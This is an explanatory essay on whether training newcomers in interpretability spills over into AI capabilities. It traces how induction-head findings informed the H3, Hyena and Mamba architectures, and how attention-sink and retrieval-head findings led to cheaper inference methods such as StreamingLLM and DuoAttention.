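# Capabilities spillover from training newcomers in interpretability

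## What the worry is and how interpretability is taught

Interpretability research explains a neural network's behavior by what happens inside it. Since late 2021, philanthropists concerned about the dangers of advanced AI have paid for courses and fellowships that teach it to newcomers. They hope that people who can see how a system works will notice when it becomes dangerous. Critics of this spending fear that the findings, the tools and the newly trained people could also make AI more powerful, because engineers who understand a system can often improve it.

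In this debate, capability work means work that mainly makes AI systems more powerful, cheaper or more widely useful. Spillover is any capability gain that results from work or training meant for safety. Many writers call this "capabilities externalities".

### Some basic concepts

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each one as a long list of numbers. The lists pass through a stack of layers, each of which adds something to them, and from the final list the model predicts the next token. The numbers it computes on the way are its activations. Information moves between tokens through attention heads, small components in every layer. While the model processes the word "it", for instance, a head may copy in information from the noun that "it" refers to. The rule a head follows comes from training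 rather than from a programmer, so researchers have to work out afterwards what it is.

Mechanistic interpretability looks for the algorithms that a network's parts carry out. For example, given the words "Bob and Alice went to the store and Alice gave an apple to", GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, predicts "Bob" rather than "Alice". Researchers at Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit in Berkeley, traced this behavior to particular attention heads, as Nadeau and colleagues (2022) recount in *Apply to the Redwood Research Mechanistic Interpretability Experiment (REMIX)*. Some heads detect that one name occurs twice, others suppress the repeated name, and a last group copies the remaining name into the prediction. This explanation was incomplete. When the researchers removed the heads they held mainly responsible, the model lost surprisingly little of its ability,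 because other heads changed their behavior to compensate.

Besides heads, researchers study features, which are patterns in a model's activations that correspond to recognizable concepts. Many neurons are usually thought to respond to more than one feature. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) gives the example of a neuron that responds to both cats and cars. The leading explanation is superposition. A space with *n* dimensions has only *n* directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions that are almost at right angles grows exponentially with *n*. A network that assigns its features to such directions can hold far more features than it has neurons. The features interfere with one another slightly, but this does limited damage as long as few of them are active at once.

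Researchers commonly use two tools to extract features. A probe is a small classifier trained to read one property from a model's activations, such as whether a sentence is true, so the researcher has to choose the property in advance. A sparse autoencoder, which doesn't require that choice, is a separate network that converts an activation *a* into a much longer list of numbers *f* and rebuilds the activation from that list as *â*. Training minimizes ‖*a* − *â*‖² + λ‖*f*‖₁. The first term penalizes differences between *a* and *â*, and the second pushes most of the numbers in *f* to zero. Each number that stays nonzero tends to represent one feature, which the researcher can name by looking at the texts that activate it.

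### What newcomers do in the programs

ARENA (the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator) is the most school-like of the safety training programs. It lasts five weeks in London, and the first week is an optional refresher on neural networks. Its eighth round, in May and June 2026, drew 571 applications and ended with 26 participants. After a morning lecture, participants program in pairs. In the interpretability week they build a transformer from scratch, study induction heads (attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it), go through the Bob-and-Alice result, and work with probes and sparse autoencoders. They then spend a week each on reinforcement learning, testing language models, and a project of their own. ARENA reports that participants' average self-rating in mechanistic interpretability rose from 3.7 to 6.4 out of ten. Self-ratings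 are weak evidence of skill, and some participants said they finished only about half of that week's material. A graduate can probably follow and repeat published work, but learning to lead new work takes longer.

That is the purpose of MATS (Machine Alignment Transparency and Security), a full-time, 12-week research fellowship in Berkeley or London that some ARENA graduates go on to. It has no set curriculum. Fellows usually settle on a project with a mentor, often a researcher at a safety organization or a frontier lab (a company that trains the most capable models), then write a research plan and present a poster at a closing symposium (MATS, 2026). About three quarters stay on for a funded extension of six to twelve months. According to MATS's *Frequently asked questions*, fellows should expect at least an hour a week with their mentor, and most also meet weekly with a research manager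 who helps when a project stalls. Interpretability is one of many subjects at MATS, alongside policy, computer security and, more recently, biosecurity.

Neel Nanda, who leads the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, runs a MATS stream on the subject. In *I am looking for people who want to be supervised by me*, Nanda (2025) asks applicants to spend about 12 hours on a research problem of their choice. About 32 of them enter a five-week online phase that ends in a two-week research sprint in pairs, and about eight continue to the 12-week in-person phase. In one recent cohort, five of the eight had minimal prior experience in interpretability. Even so, the typical fellow publishes at least one paper as joint first author at a leading machine learning venue. Nanda has also become pessimistic about reverse-engineering whole networks and now favors, among other things, using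 interpretability for practical tasks. This change matters for capabilities spillover because product teams may well be able to use the tools that work for safety teams.

Research produced during training can spread widely. MATS highlights a 2023 paper by Hoagy Cunningham and colleagues among its fellows' research. The paper showed that sparse autoencoders find features in a language model that are easier to interpret than those found by other methods.

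REMIX, Redwood Research's bootcamp, was something between a course and a fellowship. It first ran in the winter of 2022–23 and lasted a month. In the call for applicants, Redwood said it expected 30 to 50 people and set aside Monday of the first week for software for taking networks apart, Tuesday and Wednesday for induction heads, Thursday for a small model that checks whether parentheses balance, and Friday for the Bob-and-Alice result. After that, small groups were to look for new explanations of behaviors in GPT-2 small and test them by "causal scrubbing", a Redwood procedure that can refute a proposed explanation but cannot confirm one. Nadeau and colleagues accepted applicants who were unsure whether they wanted a long-term career in AI safety, and told them that the skills would also be useful in machine learning research more broadly.

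Coefficient Giving, the grantmaker called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, funds much of this training. It grew out of a partnership with Good Ventures, Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz's foundation. Together, the two supplied about $20.0 million of the $20.9 million in cash donations that MATS's *Financial Transparency* page lists for 2025. Good Ventures' *Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator* (2025) records a grant of about $1.04 million to ARENA in January 2025.

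### Why the line is hard to draw

Safety work is often harder to tell apart from capability work than the definitions suggest. One example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's answers and training pushes the model toward the ones they prefer. ARENA teaches RLHF as the dominant alignment method, the main way of making a model behave as people want. But the same training also turns a raw text predictor into an instruction-following assistant that a company can sell.

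*Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* (Hobbhahn and Chan, 2023) sets out the worry about interpretability and gathers researchers' opinions on it, some of which discuss RLHF. Marius Hobbhahn had been a MATS fellow that winter. Stephen Casper remarked that RLHF was already changing the world while people were only beginning to ask whether it had done more good than harm. He suspected that mechanistic interpretability mattered less either way. Nanda thought that combining the two, in interpretability-assisted RLHF, would easily improve both alignment and capabilities, and he considered it important to practice.

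Not all interpretability researchers regard capabilities gains as accidents. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) lists better network design, training and inference (running a finished model) among the field's possible benefits. A researcher's intentions therefore matter little compared with the main effect of the work, which may become clear only years later.

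### Four routes from interpretability to capabilities

Hobbhahn and Chan describe three ways in which interpretability research can raise capabilities. The most obvious is a direct insight, where someone tries to make a network easier to understand and finds that it also performs better. In April 2023 they knew of no such case. The nearest was SoLU, a change to a network's neurons that made some of them easier to interpret with almost no loss in performance. Casper observed that interpretable models are usually less capable. Superposition is still the reason to take the possibility seriously. Bereska and Gavves point out that packing many features into few neurons may let a model represent more concepts with limited computing power, so anyone who fully understood the packing might be able to improve it. Hobbhahn and Chan imagine a breakthrough that cuts the computing power transformers need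 by a factor of ten.

Interpretability can also motivate somebody else's insight, and here Hobbhahn and Chan did have examples. Two capability papers, one of which introduced an architecture called H3, cited Anthropic's work on induction heads as a core motivation, and the researchers confirmed this when asked. An interpretability team has little control over this route once it has published, because the people who pick up the idea may have no interest in safety.

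Faster iteration comes more from tools than from ideas. If engineers can reliably check inside a model for a concept they want it to learn, they can keep adjusting the training and checking again without waiting for faults to appear in the model's answers. How much time this saves depends on how good the tools are.

Interpretability methods were not very good in 2023, which makes the record up to then less reassuring. Hobbhahn and Chan found that interpretability had led to very few capability gains, and that most advances had come from high-level ideas and trial and error. But they also thought a method's potential for capabilities likely rises with its usefulness for safety, so the small number of gains might only show that the field was still behind. Commenting on their essay, Lucius Bushnaq, an interpretability researcher at Apollo Research, guessed that proper alignment requires understanding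 language models well enough to write one as good as GPT-2 by hand. He expected that much insight to carry a high risk of massive capability improvements. These arguments are reasons not to assume the early record will continue, but they are not evidence that spillover has happened.

In a fourth route, which requires no discovery, someone trained for safety research moves to capability work, either immediately or after some years in a safety team. Interpretability may have little to do with this, since the skills that carry over are general. ARENA's participants, for example, also learn to build and fine-tune language models. ARENA says the skills it teaches apply to both kinds of work, so it selects applicants partly on how likely they are to go into AI safety rather than general AI development.

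### The field and the newcomer

The effect of interpretability research as a whole on capabilities is easy to confuse with the counterfactual effect of training one more newcomer. The counterfactual effect is the difference between what happens with that training and what would have happened without it. Most of the published argument concerns the field as a whole. In the induction-head case, for example, the finding came from a team at a frontier lab and would have been available to others whether or not any bootcamp had admitted another student.

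There are good reasons to think a newcomer's effect is much smaller. A few findings account for most of the impact of research. Hobbhahn and Chan considered it very unlikely that a beginner's first project, especially one without a mentor, could do a lot of harm. Nanda thought that newcomers worry about this far too much. Some of them would also have learned the material anyway. ARENA's participants estimated that covering the full content alone would have taken them about 9.6 weeks on average. By that measure, the course saves a motivated person about a month. But the estimate leaves out people who would never have started, and one participant said that the main benefit was the structure and motivation "for it to actually happen".

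The reassurance is also weaker for MATS than for a first attempt at home. MATS fellows have experienced mentors who steer them toward problems that matter, and the sparse autoencoder paper shows how influential a fellowship project can be. MATS had also supported over 630 researchers across all its subjects by August 2026, and an effect too small to notice in one person may matter across several hundred.

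Funders already reason this way about the benefits. In *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (2026), a member of Coefficient Giving's staff argues that permanently drawing one equally talented friend into the field can nearly double a person's lifetime impact. The author grants that such work can do harm but expects thoughtful efforts to be very positive on balance. The same reasoning applies to harms, since a recruit who would otherwise have stayed out of AI but ends up in capability work adds a career's worth of effort to it.

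## Findings about model internals that led to new architectures

The best documented case of spillover is the H3 architecture, which is Hobbhahn and Chan's example of interpretability motivating somebody else's insight. The case begins with induction heads, which complete the pattern [A][B] … [A] with [B], whatever the tokens are. For example, once a story has introduced a "Mrs Okonjo", a model with induction heads predicts "Okonjo" after the next "Mrs", even if the name was rare in its training data.

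When a text contains [A][B] and then [A] again, two attention heads in different layers work together to predict [B]. In the earlier layer, a previous-token head copies information about each token into the next one, so [B] carries the information that it followed [A]. At the second [A], an induction head in the later layer uses this information to attend to [B] and copies it into the prediction. A single-layer transformer can't do this, because the induction head needs the previous-token head's output.

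Researchers at Anthropic had worked this out in very small models. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) studied how much it matters in large ones. Language models predict the end of a long text better than its beginning because they use what they have already read, an ability known as in-context learning. Olsson and colleagues measured it as the difference in prediction error between the 50th and the 500th token. They followed 34 transformers through training and disabled attention heads more than 50,000 times to see what changed. In models with more than one layer, in-context learning appeared abruptly, after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training, and induction heads formed in the same short period. A change to the architecture that altered when the heads formed also altered when in-context learning appeared.

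From this, Olsson and colleagues hypothesized that induction heads, including looser versions that match similar tokens rather than identical ones, might account for most in-context learning in transformers of every size. They had strong causal evidence for small attention-only models. For large models the evidence was mainly correlational, and they warned that something else could explain the correlation. Even unproven, the hypothesis was useful to people designing rivals to the transformer, because it identified one simple skill that a good language model probably needs. They could test for that skill in a tiny model before paying to train a big one.

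### How H3 turned the finding into a layer

Designers wanted a rival because attention is expensive on long texts. It compares every token with every token before it, so the work grows with the square of the length. A state-space model (SSM) avoids the comparisons. It reads one token at a time and keeps a summary of fixed size, called the state. At step *i* it updates the state *x* from the input *u* and computes an output *y*:

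*x*ᵢ = **A***x*ᵢ₋₁ + **B***u*ᵢ
*y*ᵢ = **C***x*ᵢ + **D***u*ᵢ

Training sets the four matrices. When generating text, the model needs only the current state, so the thousandth token takes no more computation than the tenth. During training, the whole text is available at once, so the outputs can be computed together. Each output is a weighted sum of the inputs so far, with weights that depend only on how many steps back each input lies. This is a convolution, which the fast Fourier transform computes for *N* tokens in roughly *N* log *N* steps. Going from 1,000 to 10,000 tokens multiplies *N*² by 100 but *N* log *N* by only about 13.

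State space models did well on audio and time series but trailed transformers on language. To find out why, Fu, Dao and colleagues built two small tests in *Hungry Hungry Hippos* (2022). They cited the Anthropic paper for the view that skills like these explain most in-context learning. In the induction test, a special marker appears somewhere in a string of 30 tokens and again at the end, and the model must produce the token that followed the marker the first time. In the associative recall test, the model reads key-value pairs, such as "a 2 c 4 b 3 d 1", followed by one of the keys, and must produce its value. If the key is "a", the answer is 2.

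Two existing SSMs, S4D and Gated State Spaces, did much worse than attention on both tests. Fu and colleagues concluded that SSMs lacked two abilities. They couldn't reliably remember a token that followed a particular event, and they couldn't compare tokens at different places in the text. H3, short for Hungry Hungry Hippos, was their attempt to supply both. The layer makes three versions of its input, **Q**, **K** and **V**, as attention does, and combines them with two SSMs:

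output = **Q** ⊙ SSM_diag( SSM_shift(**K**) ⊙ **V** )

The symbol ⊙ means elementwise multiplication. SSM_shift uses a matrix that moves every entry of its state down one place, so the state is a list of the most recent tokens. Multiplying its output by **V** can therefore pass on a value only if the right key came just before it. SSM_diag then stores that value for the rest of the text, and multiplying by **Q** outputs it when the key appears again. In the example above, the first "a" allows the 2 to pass to SSM_diag, which stores it until the final "a" triggers its output.

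The design closely resembles an induction head, with SSM_shift doing the job of the previous-token head and the multiplication by **Q** doing the job of the search. In an appendix, Fu and colleagues use a construction from Olsson and colleagues to sketch how two layers of attention solve associative recall, and they note that the first layer approximates a shift matrix. They took the multiplications from linear attention, an older approximation of attention that takes less compute and has nothing to do with interpretability.

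They then trained language models of about 125 million parameters on the same 50 billion tokens of web text. The table shows the results alongside the test scores. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token, so lower is better.

| Layer | Induction test | Recall test | Perplexity | Perplexity with two attention layers added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S4D | 35.6% | 86.0% | 24.9 | not reported |
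| Gated State Spaces | 6.8% | 78.0% | 24.0 | 19.8 |
| H3 | 100% | 99.8% | 21.0 | 19.6 |
| Attention (transformer) | 100% | 100% | 20.6 | does not apply |

Without attention layers, H3 reduced the gap to the transformer from at least 3.4 points to 0.4, which is good evidence that the tests measured something real. With two attention layers added (last column), H3 beat the transformer by a full point, but Gated State Spaces did nearly as well despite failing the induction test almost completely. Presumably the two attention layers can do the recalling for the whole model, so it matters much less whether the other layers can. The interpretability-inspired design therefore made a large difference to models without attention and a small one to hybrids.

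Fu and colleagues scaled the hybrid up to 2.7 billion parameters. On the Pile, a large public collection of text, it reached a perplexity of 5.4, compared with 5.7 for GPT-Neo, a transformer of the same size also trained on the Pile. After a prompt of 1,536 tokens, a hybrid with 1.3 billion parameters generated 1,240 tokens per second, 2.4 times as many as a similar transformer. With a prompt of 512 tokens, it was only about 1.5 times as fast. The finding about induction heads contributed little to this speed. Every SSM can generate text without rereading what came before, and the training speed came from FlashConv, a set of algorithms that Fu and colleagues wrote to make better use of graphics chips. The finding instead helped make an already efficient kind of model accurate enough to be worth using.

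### From H3 to Hyena and Mamba

Hyena came two months after H3, from an overlapping group at Stanford and the Mila institute in Montreal. In *Hyena Hierarchy*, Poli, Massaroli and colleagues (2023) kept H3's alternation of convolutions and multiplications but allowed any number of rounds and replaced the SSMs with filters generated by a small neural network. H3 is the special case with two rounds. They also kept the induction and recall tests, which they describe as grounded in mechanistic interpretability, and made them harder by enlarging the vocabulary and lengthening the text. At 335 million parameters, Hyena matched a transformer's perplexity with 20% less training compute. The layer ran twice as fast as highly optimized attention on 8,000 tokens and about 100 times as fast on 64,000.

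H3 and Hyena turned out to be worse at recall than their test scores suggested. In *Zoology* (2023), Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues trained 17 models on the same data and found that H3, Hyena and similar designs still had higher perplexity than attention models on the Pile, by as much as 2.1 points. On average, 82% of the gap came from tokens that complete a pair seen earlier in the same text, although these make up 6.4% of the data. On these tokens, a transformer with 70 million parameters did better than a Hyena model with 1.4 billion.

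The test was partly to blame. It asked for one recall per text, always at the same position and from a vocabulary of a few dozen tokens at most, whereas ordinary prose requires many recalls at varying distances and from a vocabulary of thousands. H3 and Hyena mix tokens with filters that stay the same whatever the text contains, and Arora and colleagues proved that such models must grow wider as the text gets longer to perform these recalls. They proposed letting the mixing depend on the input. Hybrids that used a little attention, only where the model needs to recall something, closed 97.4% of the gap.

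Gu and Dao (2023) arrived at input dependence in the same month, in *Mamba*. Tri Dao had co-led the work on H3 and co-written the Hyena paper, and Albert Gu had developed many of the SSMs that H3 builds on. They argued that earlier SSMs can't keep one token and ignore another because their matrices are the same for every token. They showed this with a selective copying test, in which the model must reproduce certain tokens from a string and skip the irrelevant ones scattered among them. H3 scored 57% and Hyena 30%.

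Mamba computes some of the matrices from the current token. In the simplest case, the update of the state *h* becomes

*h*ₜ = (1 − *g*ₜ) *h*ₜ₋₁ + *g*ₜ *x*ₜ

where *g*ₜ is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the token *x*ₜ. If *g*ₜ is near 0, the model ignores the token, and if it is near 1, the token overwrites what the model has stored. The change raised the score of a plain SSM on selective copying from 18% to 97%, without any of H3's multiplications. It has a price, since an update that varies from token to token is no longer a convolution and the Fourier shortcut stops working. Gu and Dao therefore wrote an algorithm that runs the update directly in the fastest memory of a graphics chip, with a cost that grows in proportion to the length of the text.

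Mamba was trained on the induction test with strings of 256 tokens and then solved it perfectly on strings of more than a million. No other model in the comparison handled strings more than twice as long as its training strings. The largest Mamba language model, with 2.8 billion parameters, averaged 63.3% on a set of standard language tests, compared with 61.7% for Pythia, a transformer with 6.9 billion parameters, and 58.0% for H3, a hybrid model of about Mamba's size. Mamba also generated text about five times as fast as a transformer of its size.

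Mamba took the induction test and H3's block from its predecessors. Gu and Dao name the test among the tasks that gave them the intuition for their design, and they merged the block with the feed-forward part of a transformer layer. The merged block still contains a short convolution over neighboring tokens. This convolution descends from SSM_shift, the part of H3 that most resembles a previous-token head, but Gu and Dao regard it as a standard component. The gain on selective copying came from making the update depend on the input, and they point out that this generalizes the gates used in recurrent neural networks since the 1990s.

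Mamba also completes patterns differently from a transformer. *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks* (2026) reports that Mamba's internal states become similar when a sequence repeats, but that it needs a longer context than a transformer before induction emerges. A state-space model such as Mamba builds its record of the text gradually, whereas an attention head can copy a token at once.

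### The hybrids of 2025 and 2026

Mamba's layers have been used alongside attention in released models, though Mamba did not replace the transformer. IBM's Granite 4.0 and Nvidia's Nemotron-H, two families of open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run) from 2025, use Mamba-2, Dao and Gu's revised version, in place of most of their attention layers. Alibaba's Qwen3-Next, also from 2025, has a similar structure but uses Gated DeltaNet, which its inventors presented as an improvement on Mamba-2. Alibaba is one of the leading developers of open-weight models, so descendants of Mamba are now used in models close to the best open-weight ones. Whether the strongest closed models use them is unknown, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google don't publish the architectures of their current systems.

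Hybrid models have a weaker connection to interpretability. They keep some attention layers because a fixed-size state can hold only a limited amount of information, and attention is still the most dependable way to look something up in a long text. In Fu and colleagues' own comparison, passing the induction test lowered perplexity by only 0.2 points once a model had two attention layers. They also acknowledged that earlier work on Gated State Spaces had already combined attention with state-space layers.

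### Whether the architects needed the interpretability paper

The researchers who designed H3 and Hyena give interpretability a good deal of credit. Fu and colleagues write that work on the mechanisms inside transformers informed both H3's design and their choice of tests. In the blog post *H3*, Fu, Dao and colleagues (2023) describe the layer as "designed explicitly to solve associative recall" and report that on a harder version of the test, with strings of 40 tokens, the older SSMs got only 20% to 27% right while H3 got 99%. The Hyena paper goes further, saying in its acknowledgments that the work "would not have been possible" without several things, including research on the mechanisms of transformers. Acknowledgments tend to be generous, but these fit what the papers show about the design.

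But the recall test is much older than mechanistic interpretability. Fu and colleagues cite a 2016 paper by Jimmy Ba, Geoffrey Hinton and others for it. Arora and colleagues trace versions of it to 2014, and the underlying idea to 1969 work on associative memory that drew on the psychology of human recall. The designers of the new architectures were also already working on the larger problem. Gu, Dao and their colleagues had been developing SSMs since 2020, and another group published Gated State Spaces, an architecture designed for language, six months before H3.

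Olsson and colleagues gave researchers a reason to choose this test over dozens of other toy problems, most of which predict little about large models. Gu and Dao call the induction task "surprisingly predictive" of in-context learning, which they knew from the interpretability work. Olsson and colleagues also described a working mechanism, which Fu and colleagues could rebuild from components that need less compute.

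Researchers could have found the recall problem in SSMs without the induction-head finding. Arora and colleagues located it by comparing the predictions of trained models token by token, without looking inside any of them, and a group puzzled by the poor performance of SSMs on language could have done the same in 2022. But Arora and colleagues had read the interpretability papers and say that these inspired them, so they may have known where to look. The most likely effect of the induction-head finding is that H3 came somewhat earlier. The effect on Mamba is probably smaller, because its main idea has a separate history and because selective copying, a task that did not come from interpretability, exposes the same weakness.

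### The dispute over the track record

H3 became the standard example in the debate on AI safety forums. *Interpretability Externalities Case Study*, a 2023 forum post, presents it as the first real instance of a worry that had been mostly theoretical. According to the post, H3 and Hyena will probably not bring powerful AI much closer, and this type of architecture is unlikely to become the state of the art. But the post describes the case as a sign that understanding systems better will also lead to capability advances, and therefore as a reason to think harder about publishing.

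The most detailed reply came from someone who disagreed. This must be Lawrence Chan, because the writer mentions a discussion "with Marius" that led to *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?*, an essay Chan wrote with Marius Hobbhahn. Chan said people had credited interpretability with capability advances before, but none of these advances had contributed to state-of-the-art models or persisted as models grew. Chan attributed the failures to the "bitter lesson", the observation that clever structure built into a network usually loses out to more computing power. The thread lists a few exceptions, such as attention and layer normalization. Chan added that because so few advances last, we learn little from each failure, and a single advance that did last could have a very large effect.

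Another commenter in the thread countered that interpretability had produced just as few lasting gains for alignment as for capabilities, and that more papers had tried to use it for capabilities than for safety. Others objected that most interpretability researchers were not yet trying to solve a concrete safety problem, and that pessimism about the field's usefulness should apply equally to safety and capabilities. That seems right, and it fits Hobbhahn and Chan's own caution about reading much into the early record.

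A stronger claim comes from a separate exchange, in which someone challenged critics to name one substantial state-of-the-art advance that transparency research (another name for interpretability) had decisively influenced. This person wrote that the record was "pretty much zero capabilities externalities". The writer was probably Dan H, a forum user who argued elsewhere, in very similar terms, that transparency had not affected general capabilities. The proposed way to settle such questions was to apply a safety method, measure both safety and general ability, and see which scores change.

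That procedure would have missed H3. Disabling attention heads in a small transformer doesn't improve it, so Olsson and colleagues' methods would have passed as harmless. The gain appeared nine months later, at a different institution and in a different kind of model. This kind of measurement can detect spillover from a tool applied directly to a model, but not from an idea. Some influence wouldn't even leave a citation, for instance if reading interpretability papers helped engineers think more clearly about transformers.

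Christopher Potts of Stanford gives two counterexamples in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*. He writes that the discovery of induction heads led to better state space models (SSMs). He also cites Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus, who in 2013 devised a method for seeing what an image classifier responds to and used it to find a state-of-the-art classifier for ImageNet, then the standard test of image recognition. Their work comes close to what the challenge asked for, although it predates the safety-motivated field and concerns a different kind of network.

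Both sides' forecasts have held up poorly since 2023. Chan's claim that nothing had persisted at scale was fair when the examples were H3 and Hyena, and Arora and colleagues soon showed how far both still lagged behind attention. The claim is harder to defend now that large developers ship models with Mamba-type layers, and the case study dismissed the whole type of architecture too early. The estimate of "pretty much zero" is too low for the same reason. Still, none of this makes interpretability a major cause of progress. The part of H3 that came most directly from induction heads survives as a short convolution that its users consider ordinary, and the hybrids would probably exist without it. A fair reading is that the worry is real but the effect was modest in the best documented case.

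### Who did the work

None of the researchers behind this work needed a bootcamp. Twenty-six people at Anthropic wrote the induction-head paper, including the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and Neel Nanda, who now supervises MATS fellows. H3 came from university groups at Stanford and Buffalo. Its acknowledgments list American science and defense agencies and many technology companies, but no AI safety funder. Hyena and Mamba came from the same circle of academic researchers, who were trying to make language models cheaper and had no particular connection to safety.

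The dates also suggest that Redwood's REMIX training program did not contribute to H3. Olsson and colleagues published their paper on induction heads in March 2022, and H3 appeared in the last days of that December, about when the first REMIX participants were beginning to study induction heads. The case is therefore relevant to training programs only indirectly, to the extent that their graduates go on to make similarly important findings.

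## Findings about model internals that make models cheaper to run

While the designers of H3 and its descendants tried to replace attention, most companies kept it and looked for ways to run it more cheaply. Several of their methods are based on what researchers noticed inside trained models. Lower running costs are themselves a capability gain, and they also help companies train better models. In reinforcement learning, a model has to generate huge numbers of answers, and Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) identifies this step as the main bottleneck.

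### What a model fetches for every token

To generate each token, the chip running a language model fetches the model's weights (the numbers set in training) and the stored results for earlier tokens. The arithmetic is quick by comparison, so the time per token depends mostly on how many bytes the chip fetches, as Xiaomi's MiMo team explains in *Full-Pipeline Inference Optimization for MiMo-V2.5 Series* (2026).

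The stored results make up the key-value cache. For every token, an attention head computes a key, which later tokens use to decide how much attention to pay to it, and a value, which is the information they receive if they do. Keys and values don't change once computed, so the model keeps them. Llama-3-8B, an open-weight model from Meta, has 32 layers with 8 key-value heads each. Each head stores 128 numbers for the key and 128 for the value, at two bytes per number:

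32 × 8 × (128 + 128) × 2 bytes = 131,072 bytes per token

For a text of about a million tokens, the cache takes up 137 GB. *DuoAttention* (Xiao, Tang and colleagues, 2024) also gives this figure. The model's weights take up only about 16 GB. A standard 80 GB graphics chip can't hold such a cache, let alone fetch it quickly for every new token.

A mixture-of-experts design reduces the number of weights a large model uses for each token. MiMo-V2-Flash, for example, has 309 billion weights but uses only 15 billion of them per token. Most of its layers contain 256 small networks, called experts, and a router picks eight of them for each token. A server that handles many users at once can also share the weights it fetches among them, but not the cache, because each conversation has its own. In long conversations, the server can therefore end up fetching more cache data than weights.

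### Attention sinks

*Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (Xiao, Tian and colleagues, 2023) showed that Llama-2-13B works far better with a limited cache if the cache keeps the first few tokens as well as the most recent ones. When the cache held only the latest 1,024 tokens of a long book, the model broke down, with a perplexity of 5,158. Perplexity fell to 5.40 when the cache held the book's first four tokens and the latest 1,020.

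The cause is the softmax in the attention formula, which makes a head's attention weights add up to one. Even when no token is relevant, the head's attention has to go somewhere. Models learn to put it on the first few tokens, which are visible to every later token, and Xiao, Tian and colleagues named these tokens attention sinks. Suppose the first token receives 90% of a head's attention. If the software deletes that token, the remaining weights must grow tenfold to add up to one, and the head passes on ten times as much irrelevant information. The content of the first tokens hardly matters, as perplexity was 5.60 with four line breaks in their place.

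StreamingLLM, the method built on this finding, keeps four sink tokens and a sliding window and needs no retraining. It stayed stable on texts of four million tokens. It ran up to 22.2 times as fast per token as recomputing the whole window for every new token, which is very slow but was the only other method that produced acceptable text. StreamingLLM saves nothing compared with a plain window, but it makes the window usable. The model can't recall anything that has left the window, so the method suits an endless chat better than questions about a long report. Nvidia, Intel and Hugging Face have all added it to their software for running models, and *Metronome* (2026) describes a version for vLLM, another popular serving program.

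Developers have since built sinks into the models themselves. In a 2023 blog post, Evan Miller had proposed adding 1 to the denominator of the softmax so that a head could pay almost no attention to anything. OpenAI's gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models from August 2025, uses a learned number *s* for each head instead:

weight on token *j* = exp(*a*ⱼ) / ( exp(*s*) + Σₖ exp(*a*ₖ) )

Here *a*ⱼ is the match between the current token and token *j*. If *s* is much larger than all the matches, every weight is close to zero. OpenAI cites both Miller and the StreamingLLM paper in its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025).

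Xiaomi adopted the same formula for MiMo-V2-Flash and first tested it on a 32-billion-parameter model. In the windowed versions, most layers attended to only the latest 128 or 512 tokens, and the rest attended to the whole text. MMLU and BBH test general knowledge and reasoning, and NoLiMa and MRCR test the use of long texts.

| Attention | MMLU | BBH | NoLiMa | MRCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole text in every layer | 57.3 | 54.7 | 49.7 | 32.5 |
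| 128-token windows, no sink | 54.9 | 52.4 | not reported | not reported |
| 128-token windows, learned sink | 58.3 | 56.1 | 51.2 | 34.4 |
| 512-token windows, learned sink | 58.3 | 54.9 | 38.5 | 19.6 |

Without the sink, short windows lowered the model's scores by more than two points on both general tests. With it, the model slightly outperformed one with full attention. In the finished MiMo-V2-Flash, only 9 of 48 layers store the whole text, so the cache should be about 5.3 times smaller for long texts, though Xiaomi describes the reduction as nearly six times. This reduction comes from the windows, which researchers were already using in 2020. The sink removes the loss of quality that had discouraged developers from making windows so short.

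It also takes engineering work to turn a smaller cache into a cheaper service. MiMo-V2.5-Pro, a later model, stores the whole text in only 10 of its 70 layers, so its cache should shrink to about a seventh. But the serving software Xiaomi started from kept the full cache for every layer. Xiaomi's engineers had to divide the memory into two pools and rewrite the rules for reusing stored text before they got roughly seven times the capacity in production.

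Other developers disagree about how useful a built-in sink is. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) includes one and reports a cache about 2% the size of a common baseline's at a million tokens, but nearly all of that reduction comes from merging the entries of many tokens into one and storing them with fewer bits. MiniMax, another Chinese developer, tried OpenAI's version and left it out. According to *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026), the first token still acted as a sink in several heads, and perplexity did not consistently improve. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) covers designs that place the learned number elsewhere in the formula. *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (2025) multiplies the output of attention by a gate, a factor that can fall to near zero. Models trained this way on 3.5 trillion tokens performed better and had no sinks.

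### Retrieval heads

StreamingLLM discards the middle of a long text, but a few attention heads, called retrieval heads, copy information from it. *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality* (2024) finds them with a test in which researchers hide a sentence in a long, unrelated text and ask the model about it. A head copies a token from the hidden sentence when it attends most strongly to that token and the model writes the same token next. The head's retrieval score reflects how much of the sentence it copies. Retrieval heads resemble induction heads, and a model keeps using the same ones after further training on longer texts or on chat.

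The paper describes this discovery as a significant step for mechanistic interpretability. On efficiency, it only advises anyone compressing the cache to take retrieval heads into account. Two of its authors, Guangxuan Xiao and Yao Fu, then worked on DuoAttention, which applied this advice and measured the savings.

DuoAttention gives each key-value head a gate *α* between 0 and 1, which mixes the head's normal output with the output it would produce if it could see only the sinks and the recent tokens:

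output = *α* · (full attention) + (1 − *α*) · (sinks and recent tokens only)

DuoAttention freezes the model and trains only the gates. It hides ten 32-word passkeys in a long text and penalizes any difference from the original model's output when the model recalls the passkeys. It also penalizes large gates, so a gate stays near 1 only if restricting its head would damage recall. Training takes a few hours on eight graphics chips. Afterwards, heads with high gates keep their full cache and the others keep a short one. DuoAttention uses the idea of retrieval heads but not the original score, because attention patterns alone can miss heads that matter.

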